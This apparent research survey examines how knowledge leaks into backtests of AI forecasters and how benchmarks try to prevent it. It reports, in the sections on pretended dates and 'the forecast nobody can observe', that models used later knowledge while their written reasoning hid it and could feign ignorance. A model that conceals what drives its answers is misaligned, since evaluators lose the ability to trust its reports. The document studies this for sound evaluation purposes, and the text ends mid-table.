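Alur and colleagues used date limits much like those of El Lahib and colleagues but report far less leakage. One reason is that they examined short extracts, while El Lahib and colleagues counted any later information anywhere on a page, even if it was irrelevant to the question. Leakage also depends on the forecasting model, so a rate measured with one model may not hold for another. Alur and colleagues found that 17% of gpt-oss-120b's searches leaked.

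Comparing backtests with live forecasts avoids the need to label leaks. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested financial forecasts with no date check, with a date check, and with a date check plus a filter. Stricter controls brought the backtest scores closer to the live ones. This would be expected if leakage had inflated the backtest scores, but a filter that removes legitimate evidence would also lower them.

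### How filters bias the remaining evidence

A filter can distort a test even when it removes every leak. Suppose a Norhaven newspaper reported in September 2025 that most councillors opposed the tram line, and the editor added the result to the same page after the vote in November. The original report would have misled a forecaster who read it on 1 October. In the backtest, the filter discards the page because of the update, so the model never retrieves the misleading report and makes a better forecast than it would have made at the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that this effect can make forecasters look too capable.

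Filtering can also bias the evidence against the correct answer, if it removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine* has access to the question and its known answer. Wang and colleagues report that it withheld an accurate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, apparently because the forecast matched the outcome. A filter without access to the answer avoids this bias. But if it discards all speculation about later events, as the one in *OracleProto* does, the model loses expert forecasts that a person could have consulted.

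Missing results can also be a clue. If the council approves the tram line, the filter will discard hundreds of pages that mention the approval. If the council never votes, the filter will have much less to discard. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues replace the results they remove, so a model could in principle guess from a short list that something had happened.

Restoring an old version of a page avoids these problems better than deleting it. Wang and colleagues do this for Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. On other sites, they remove lists of recommended articles and live displays before judging the main text, so a new headline in a sidebar doesn't disqualify an old report. But they have to withhold the Norhaven newspaper's page unless their archive contains a copy from before the vote.

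## Can the choice of questions give the answers away?

A backtest can give away its answers even if the model learned nothing about the outcomes in training and no search result reveals them. The tester chooses the questions after the outcomes are known, so a model may be able to infer an answer from the fact that a question was included.

### Questions that only one answer could settle

Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Their example is a question somebody might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 could include the question with the answer no. Nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knew the test was from 2025 could therefore infer that the answer was no.

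Questions with a distant deadline can instead give away that the answer is yes, as with the Norhaven tram line before 2040. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036.

This kind of selection distorts scores even if no model notices it. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 people aged 95 will reach 100. Four years later, 60 have died and the other 40, who will all reach 100, are still 99. A tester who keeps only the settled questions scores the forecasters on the 60 deaths.

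| Forecast for each person | Brier score, all 100 questions | Brier score, the 60 settled questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 0.4 had the right overall rate but now looks much worse than the one who was too pessimistic. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this effect in data from Metaculus. Among questions that have already resolved, forecasters who gave early outcomes a higher probability get better scores.

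Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset from Halawi and colleagues were questions that had resolved early and so required no forecasting. They also judged at least 10% of PROPHET (Tao and colleagues, 2025) to be trivial for anyone who knew that all its questions had resolved by August 2024. They do not describe how they counted in either case. Deciding that a question is trivial takes some judgment, unlike checking whether a deadline falls after the test date.

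If a model would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions, getting them all right would lower its overall score by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. The larger figure exceeds the 0.012 gap between gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 in the comparison by Alur and colleagues. But a model gets the full benefit only if it recognises that it is being backtested and reasons from that. Paleka and colleagues also say they have no proof that such flaws inflated the published results.

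They recommend keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. In the example, the tester would wait until all 100 people had either died or turned 100. That would bring back the 40 missing questions and put the better forecaster ahead again. A tester applying the rule in February 2026 could keep the question of whether Norhaven approves a tram line by the end of 2025, but not whether it does so by 2040. The rule is easy to apply because only the deadline matters, but it removes most questions about the distant future.

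### Questions written from later news

The deadline rule doesn't help if the question exists only because of what happened. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) have a language model write questions from news articles every day for a benchmark, Daily Oracle. They select six articles a day, and for each one the model writes two yes-or-no questions and two with four options, as if the article had not yet appeared. One question was whether, in early November 2024, somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit.

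By the end of that month, anyone could have confirmed either answer, so the question passes the deadline rule. But nobody would have thought to ask it before the discovery. The answer was yes, but a forecaster who took the question at face value should have given a probability close to zero. One who knew that the questions came from news reports would have given a much higher one. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, but they call this judgment "inherently subjective" and want better measures.

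News reports also cover events more often than non-events. A newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks events that never occur.

Writing questions from later articles can also miss companies and people that have disappeared from the news. In 2024, a tester could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer is zero, but few later articles would mention the company, so a model working from those articles is unlikely to generate the question. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that such methods rarely produce questions about bankrupt or delisted firms and so make financial forecasters look better than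 they are. A model that never predicts bankruptcy would lose few points on such a test.

One remedy is to add similar questions with the opposite outcome. For each article, Dai and colleagues tell the model to write one yes-or-no question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. That balances the answers, but it doesn't make the questions reasonable. Suppose a tester pairs the Detroit question with one about the next block, where nobody found a body. A forecaster who gives both a probability near zero gets an average Brier score of about 0.5. A forecaster who knows only that half the answers are yes can give both a probability of 0.5 and get a better score, 0.25.

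The wording may also show which question was altered. One question in Daily Oracle was whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush money trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen", and the correct answer was no. Few people would phrase it that way unless they already had Cohen in mind.

### What a weak classifier could pick up

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always choosing the same answer would score 50%. In the main text, they report over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but in the appendix they give a figure of up to 80% for the four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.

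They then rebuilt the process with a newer question-writing model and better instructions, but the classifier still answered 55% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. It scored 55% and 59% on human-written questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which is much closer to chance because nearly all of those questions have yes-or-no answers.

DeBERTa's original training took place too early to include the outcomes, but flaws in the questions may not fully explain its success. It could have learned facts about recent events from the earlier questions, or which kinds of outcome are common. In the four-option questions, a language model invented the three wrong answers, which Dai and colleagues suggest may be less plausible than the true one.

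The large models that Dai and colleagues tested seem to have used few of these clues. On 2024 questions, without access to news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 64% of yes-or-no questions and 62% of four-option questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 57% and 52%. Unlike the classifier, these models were not trained on Daily Oracle questions. The clues are therefore a greater danger when developers train a forecaster on generated questions and then test it on questions of the same kind.

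### When the answer became public

A question can be a fair forecasting target even if its outcome was settled before the as-of date, as long as nobody had made the outcome public by then. Suppose the Norhaven council votes in a closed session on 12 November and announces the result two days later. A forecaster on 13 November still has to predict the result. If newspapers report the vote on the day it happens, that forecaster can look it up, even though the question formally stays open until the end of December.

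Ma and colleagues draw this distinction in *OracleProto* and found a faulty item among their 300 questions. The question was which three drivers would finish first, second and third in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so their system would let models read pages dated up to 7 June. A report published that day already named the three drivers.

At its default setting, GPT-5.3 Codex answered without searching, relying on the general strength of the drivers and teams. It named three wrong drivers in all three attempts. At a lower reasoning setting, it searched twice, found the report and got all three names right every time. The question is worth 3 of the test's 528 points, so it accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of the lower setting's 7.1-point lead over the default. The report fell within the permitted dates, so the search filter had worked correctly.

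Ma and colleagues kept the question in their results because removing items after seeing the models' answers would change the set being scored. That is a good reason not to remove this item alone, but a tester could check every question for early reports before running any model and remove any faulty ones by the same rule.

A longer gap between the evidence and the recorded date also helps. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues end the search period two days before a question's recorded close, which would have excluded the Monaco report. They also have a language model check the retrieved articles for leaks. Neither measure helps with a question whose answer has been public for years. For example, Daily Oracle includes a question about how many US states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had calculated long before.

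Dai and colleagues try to exclude such questions. A language model gives each question 0 to 2 points on each of seven criteria, one of which is that nobody could definitively answer the question before the article appeared. A question needs at least 13 of the 14 points, so it can lose a point on this criterion and still pass. When four people rated 60 questions on this criterion, their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, so it may overstate how often the raters disagreed, but the kappa for this criterion was still the lowest of the seven.

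### Looking for the earliest date

Newer question generators try to find out when each answer first became available. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. The questions ask for a short answer, usually a name, such as that of Ukraine's next prime minister. Knowing that something happened helps much less with these questions than with yes-or-no questions.

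Over 40% of the selected questions included the answer in their own text, although the instructions prohibited this. A second model fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest, though such a search would miss a hint in different words. Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved after training on 30,000 with the leaked answers removed.

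For the training questions, Chandak and colleagues used the article's publication date, or an earlier date that the model proposed, as the resolution date. They were stricter with the test set, for which they had Grok 4.1 Fast search the web for the earliest date each question could be resolved. Only 64% of the questions passed, and 302 remained after a further check by hand. The forecasters could read only articles published at least a month before the resolution date, which gives more protection than a two-day gap but also withholds a month of legitimate news.

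*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest date on which someone could have inferred the answer to a question, even if no one had announced it. One question was which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The organisation named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5, using web search, put the earliest date at 11 November 2025. By then Canada had lost its measles-free status, and the United States and Mexico were the two remaining countries close to the 12-month limit on local transmission. Goel and colleagues discarded the question because that date fell before their test period, which began in January.

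That decision is debatable because GPT-5.5 had access to the January announcement when it judged what people could have inferred in November, and hindsight can make an outcome look more certain than it was. A forecaster who named Mexico in November might simply have made a good prediction.

Goel and colleagues also remove questions that models can confidently answer using only news up to June 2025. If they remove a question only when the confident answer is right, the remaining questions have too many surprising outcomes. Suppose ten questions each have a favourite with an 80% chance, and eight of the favourites win. Removing those eight questions leaves only the two upsets, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would look overconfident on them.

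Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 articles and ended up with 330 questions. On 229 of these, none of the four best models had the right answer as its final top prediction. GPT-5.5 gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 27.4% of its wrong top answers, which the researchers interpret as significant overconfidence. The way they selected the questions may explain part of that overconfidence.

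Questions that ask for a name can also presuppose that an event will happen. DeepSeek V4 Pro often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. That forecast can be sensible when a post might stay vacant, but it is almost certainly wrong if the question comes from an article about the person who got the job.

### Writing questions before the outcome

A writer who doesn't know the outcome can't build it into the question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents research and write 1,499 questions, then resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and had answers the agents could verify. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on the set (lower is better), GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, so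 the questions separate stronger models from weaker ones.

Once the outcomes are public, other testers can reuse such a set as a backtest for models whose training data end before the events. They still have to apply the deadline rule, because a tester who scores the set too soon will again have only the early outcomes. They also have to check that no question's answer was already public when the agents wrote the question.

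Templates leave the question writer even less to choose. Many ForecastBench questions, for example, ask whether a company's share price will rise between two dates. A tester can confirm either answer on the second date, and nobody has to decide which events are interesting. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in the other sets, but point out that much of it tests predictions about a few kinds of time series, which may be a poor guide to how well a model forecasts elections or wars.

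## Can a model be kept from using what it learned later?

For the newest models, testers have only a few months of events after the training cutoff to use. If they could keep a model from using what it learned after some earlier date, they could test it on any event since that date. A model trained on text up to January 2026 could then forecast the Norhaven tram vote of November 2025 as if it were still 1 October. Researchers have tried telling the model to ignore what it learned later, checking or hiding the information it works with, and training separate models only on text from before the chosen date.

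### Telling a model to ignore later events

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to pretend it was a certain date and gave them four kinds of task. The models had to predict a technology company's share price a year ahead, give the exact date of an event that was still to come on that date, list facts about a Wikipedia topic, or list notable computer science papers. Because a model can't leak what it never learned, the researchers first asked about the share prices and event dates without a pretended date and kept only the items the model knew.

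A price forecast counts as leaked if it is within 3% of the real price, and a list counts as leaked if it contains at least one fact or paper from after the pretended date. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the leakage rate when the prompt only stated the pretended date, and the second is the rate when the prompt also prohibited later information.

| Model | Share prices | Event dates, one week ahead | Wikipedia facts | Papers |
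|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% / 7.2% | 67.3% / 38.0% | 12.5% / 10.2% | 82.0% / 86.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% / 43.9% | 60.3% / 26.7% | 19.8% / 20.8% | 66.2% / 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% / 5.9% | 97.4% / 97.7% | 13.8% / 14.0% | 78.4% / 77.3% |

The instruction seems to have worked for share prices with GPT-4o and Gemini. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 35% would land within 3% of the price about 7% of the time by luck, so the remaining cases may not be leaks. But GPT-4o's forecasts also became useless. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, which suggests the model was avoiding the answer it had learned instead of forecasting.

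For event dates, leakage fell as the pretended date moved further back. With the instruction, GPT-4o gave the true date 38.0% of the time when the event was a week after the pretended date, 9.5% when it was a month after and 3.5% when it was a year after. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble telling whether an event close to the pretended date came before or after it. The same difficulty may explain the results for papers, since a model can remember a paper without knowing the month it appeared. No prompt brought the leakage rate for papers below 38%, even when the model was asked to check its own answer.

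*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that such instructions work much less often when a later event affects the answer indirectly. Three models switched to the answer that fitted the pretended date on 82.5% of direct questions, such as who the US president was, but on only 19.2% of questions where the later event was a hidden cause. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

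Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't change its parameters. It can avoid mentioning the pandemic and still answer "2021", because it learned that date separately. Models that reason at length before answering did better on these questions (about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3), probably because they worked out what else the pretended date would change. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also reports its largest gains on such questions, using prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge.

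### Forecasting from a pretended date

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the method on forecasting. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. By their account, 201 had resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Li and colleagues argue that if the models could ignore what they had learned since then, they should do equally well on both groups.

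All nine models did better on the earlier questions. The instruction removed 48% of the difference in Brier score. It removed 91% of the difference for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage in the training text.

When the researchers asked the models for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the explanations contained no explicit reference to later events, yet the difference remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though the reasoning models' explanations referred to later events slightly less often. A forecast may therefore rely on later facts even when the model's written reasoning mentions none.

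The size of the gap is less certain, because even a model that used nothing it learned later would probably do better on the earlier questions. From the start of 2023, events later that year are easier to forecast than events in 2025. Li and colleagues point out that human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But they forecast within two weeks of each question's opening and knew the news up to that day, so their scores don't show how hard the two groups would be to forecast from the start of 2023.

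One of the study's examples also casts doubt on how the questions were sorted. Li and colleagues treat a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff they list for the model. The model's reasoning cited a report from 25 November 2024, almost two years past the date limit it was supposed to follow. Misplaced questions like this one would make the measured gap too small.

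Comparing models on the same questions avoids both problems. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge may explain part of its lead on the late-2024 questions, but a lead that large is more likely to come from remembering the outcomes.

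### Checking each claim in the reasoning

Testers can also inspect the reasons behind a forecast and remove any that rely on later information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into single factual claims and search for the earliest date each was public. A claim counts as leaked if that date falls after the as-of date.

They then measure how much each claim influenced the forecast, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The model forecasts again with only some of the claims visible. A claim's weight is the change in the forecast's score when that claim is added, averaged over every order in which the claims could be added.

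Suppose a model gives two reasons for expecting Norhaven to approve the tram line: the largest party promised it in 2023, and the council voted for it on 12 November. The forecast has a baseline score of 0 with neither claim, and scores 0.20 with the promise alone, 0.60 with the vote alone and 0.70 with both. The promise adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.15. The vote adds 0.60 or 0.50, so its weight is 0.55. Only the claim about the vote leaked, but it accounts for 0.55 / 0.70 = 79% of the influence. Fifteen claims would have 32,768 possible combinations, so the researchers estimate the weights from a sample.

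Their forecasting method, TimeSPEC, uses the same check to prevent leakage. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising step discards every claim that is too recent, and the model searches again to replace the discarded claims. After another check, the model writes its final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

The table compares TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all three models' cutoffs. Each cell gives the leaked share of the influence, then the Brier score.

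| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | 5.2% / 0.195 | 2.7% / 0.132 | 1.0% / 0.161 |
| Date and self-review | 1.6% / 0.201 | 1.7% / 0.132 | 0.8% / 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% / 0.146 | 8.9% / 0.122 | 4.7% / 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% / 0.161 | 1.0% / 0.126 | 0.8% / 0.161 |

Compared with date-filtered search alone, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share by 83% to 89% and made the Brier score worse by 0.003 to 0.015. Performance fell more on tasks where hindsight helps more. Qwen3.5 had to rank groups of five shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, a period dominated by a pandemic that nobody could foresee at the start. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.724 with search alone and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Accuracy in predicting basketball players' salaries fell from 0.889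 to 0.695. For US Supreme Court decisions, which depend mostly on older law, it fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these losses as the part of the score that came from later information. But the check also discards legitimate evidence, which may explain some of the loss. For instance, it treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it dated from 31 December.

The check is most convincing for leaks through search. On 827 questions that resolved after every cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 17–19% to 3–4%. The check is less reliable for leaks from memory because it examines only what the model writes down. A model that remembers the Norhaven vote could list only old facts that favour approval, and all of them would pass. The model making the final forecast also still has the outcome in its parameters. Zhang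 and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks this knowledge without removing it.

### Hiding names and dates

In finance, researchers often hide the identifying details in a text so that the model can't connect it with what happened next. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this method on earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. They replaced names, places, dates and numbers in the chief executive's opening statement with placeholders and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It was right for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and it named the correct quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. It also recognised a 2018 call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from remarks about production delays, a large order and a network of design centres.

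A model that can't name the company may still recognise the industry or the period, which can be enough for it to recall that share prices fell soon afterwards. Asking the model to name the company can therefore prove that the disguise failed, but not that it worked.

Removing more detail also takes away facts the model could legitimately use, as happened when Lu and Setiawan hid names in fact-checking claims. If the model then does badly, the tester can't tell whether it lacks skill or needed those facts.

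Hiding company names can improve a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which a model made better predictions from anonymised headlines than from the originals, within the period covered by its training. The study's proposed explanation is that general knowledge about a company distracts the model, which hurts its predictions more than hindsight helps them. The difference between scores with and without names therefore combines several effects and can't be used to measure leakage.

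### Training only on earlier text

A model can't use later knowledge if its training text contains none. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page may be years older than its saved copy, but a copy saved in 2015 can't report events from 2016.

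Later facts can also enter a model when it is tuned to follow instructions, because people or current models usually write the tuning examples. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, then kept only those whose words all came from the source document or a short list of function words such as pronouns.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in date order. They saved a copy after each year's data, so one training run produced a model for every year from 2013 to 2024.

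Models with much earlier cutoffs show how wrong dates can let later text into the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of digitised text, mostly books from Harvard's library. The model still produced facts about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other series that the catalogue dated by their first year, so a series that began in 1900 passed the filter with all its later volumes. They also report that talkie, a model limited to text from before 1931, correctly identified the US president of 1936.

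Such leaks look rare in tests, but the tests could miss many of them. When Luo and colleagues asked about 1,168 events from after 1913, the best version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.6%. But it showed knowledge of only 20.3% of the 576 earlier events, which its training text was supposed to cover. The training text could therefore include many more later events than the model can describe, and Luo and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in larger models.

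### Why a weaker model can't take the test instead

Date-limited models are useful for studying hindsight. Yan and colleagues had their models rate 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for the share price. When the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, a rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues found no such benefit from later training text when they built share portfolios from their models' numerical representations of news. Later training text may therefore help with one financial task but not another.

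Neither result shows how a current commercial model would score without later knowledge. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a date limit reduces performance "very little", but across seven benchmarks their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B. Even Gemma-3-1B, with a quarter of the parameters, scored 58.5%. The date limit is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since the version they compared was trained on text up to the end of 2024. They attribute most of the gap to scale, and both Gemma models are far smaller than the leading systems.

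Text from earlier dates is also scarcer and of lower quality. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes two models with the same design and amount of training computation, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on modern web pages. According to *Introducing talkie*, the model trained on older text was weaker. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap in tests of knowledge, and the developers suspect that poorly scanned text and a different range of subjects explain the rest.

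If a date-limited model forecasts an event well, the event was predictable without hindsight. A bad forecast doesn't show that the event was unpredictable, because a stronger model might still have succeeded. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which offers models with cutoffs from 1999 onwards, therefore presents them as a "conservative lower bound". Yan and colleagues also say that they don't intend to replace leading commercial models. To test a leading commercial model as of 2020, its developer would have to train a version of it on text up to 2020.

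### The forecast nobody can observe

A tester wants to know what a model would have predicted if the same training had stopped at the as-of date, but the only model available has also trained on later data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, however the tester words the instruction, this model's answers can't determine what the model stopped at that date would have said.

If a model is told not to use what it learned later, a correct forecast could mean that it followed the instruction and reasoned well, or that it ignored the instruction and remembered the outcome. A wrong forecast could be a real error, or it could come from a model that knows the outcome and imitates what people expected at the time. The forecast alone therefore doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge.

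Their own experiment shows that an instruction may achieve little. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For the few quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. Even a drop in accuracy after 2010 would not have proved that the instruction worked, because the model might only have been imitating ignorance.

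The argument also applies to further training meant to make a model forget. The model may have lost the knowledge or only learned not to reveal it, and a tester would have to examine its parameters to find out which. The argument applies to TimeSPEC too if the model making the final forecast was trained on the outcome.

The proof covers only what can be established from the model's answers alone. It doesn't rule out using outside evidence, such as the clean control models that Zhang and Stadie use to estimate average leakage. It also doesn't affect tasks where hindsight makes no difference, such as copying a reported figure from a document. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that few tasks are so simple. A model that knows about the financial crisis may pick out different passages from one that doesn't when asked to list the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call.

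In principle, the argument would not apply to tests that hide names if the tester could show that nothing in the disguised text lets later knowledge change the answer and that the model still performs better than chance. The Ethan Allen call suggests that the first condition is hard to meet. The argument does not apply to date-limited models if their documents are correctly dated, but this only helps when testing forecasts by those models. For any other model, the tester has to use events from after its training data end or, to be safe, from after its release.

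## Do forecasts made before the outcome exists settle the matter?

Live forecasts avoid most of the leaks that can spoil a backtest. But a model can still score well by copying its forecasts from a betting market, by being asked easy questions, or by making one lucky guess that answers many of the questions at once.

### How live benchmarks collect and score forecasts

Every night, ForecastBench adds new questions from nine sources to its question bank. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people have already posted forecasts. The other five are databases, and a program uses fixed templates to turn their data into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the design Karger and colleagues describe, the program draws a question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which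 leaves time to survey human forecasters. Teams with AI systems get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline.

For a question from a database, the model gives up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, and ForecastBench scores each one when its date arrives. For a market question, it gives a single probability. ForecastBench scores that probability against the market's current crowd forecast until the market settles, then replaces that score with one based on the outcome.

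FutureX issues new questions every week and takes predictions on Wednesdays. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels of difficulty. Questions with a short list of options count for 10% of the overall score, questions with several correct answers for 20%, open-ended questions about slowly changing quantities for 30%, and open-ended questions about volatile quantities for 40%. Teams run their own systems and submit only the predictions.

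*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports its team's entries in three weekly rounds in September 2026, for which the organisers return results about two weeks later. The team also compared systems on ForecastBench questions, but left out three models that would have answered after the deadline, because by then they could have found the outcomes by searching.

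### What the deadline secures

If a forecast is locked before the outcome exists, the training cutoff is irrelevant, because no model can have trained on that outcome. Epoch AI therefore describes ForecastBench as free of the risk of training contamination. Search can't return the outcome either, unless someone reports it before the deadline. But when a question set is ten days old, newspapers may already have reported a few of the outcomes.

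If nobody knows the answers yet, the choice of questions can't give them away. But testers can bring back part of that problem if they score only the questions that have settled so far, because this overrepresents early outcomes, as in a backtest. Database questions avoid this because the answer becomes known on the same date whichever way it turns out. ForecastBench includes market questions that are still open by giving them provisional scores.

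Collecting forecasts before the outcome exists can't ensure that a question requires anything new. If every party has promised to support a proposal, old news is enough to predict next month's vote, so a model can score well on questions with obvious answers.

### Models and human forecasters in 2026

Early claims that models had caught up with people came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one with 177 Metaculus questions, in which a model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. The model scored 0.0999 before the researchers adjusted its probabilities, and it led only after that adjustment, which they did not make for the crowd. Wrong page dates in its search results may also have helped it.

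ForecastBench compares live forecasts by models with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure for the other systems was 14% to 16%.

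The superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard in early July, with a score of 69.3 on the Brier Index, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. ForecastBench calculates the index by adjusting Brier scores for question difficulty, taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Higher is better. A Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50, and the superforecasters' 69.3 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094.

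However, the models and the superforecasters answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and ForecastBench uses its difficulty adjustment to compare them with systems that forecast two years later. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticises this as an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute makes the same point and says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

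Metaculus puts the same questions to people and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 1.25 in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the summer results are compatible with a moderate lead for either side. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals, and the four best individual forecasters were human.

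De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in another live tournament, the Metaculus Cup, as of late August. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, may be different. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on these about a year earlier and that experts still rate the models below top superforecasters.

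### How much of the score comes from the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from the day it drew up the question set. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar is roughly a 36% forecast. A model can copy that forecast and score well without analysing the question.

Karger and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these prices in 2024, using the same reasoning instructions. On market questions, its Brier score was 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without it. On database questions, which have no crowd forecast, it scored 0.138 both times. The median forecast from a survey of the general public scored 0.089 on the market questions, better than Claude even with the price. The comparison used only 76 market forecasts, so the size of the gain from seeing the price is uncertain.

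*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a much larger analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, used 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. ForecastBench runs its own models on each question set twice, once with the price and once without. The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
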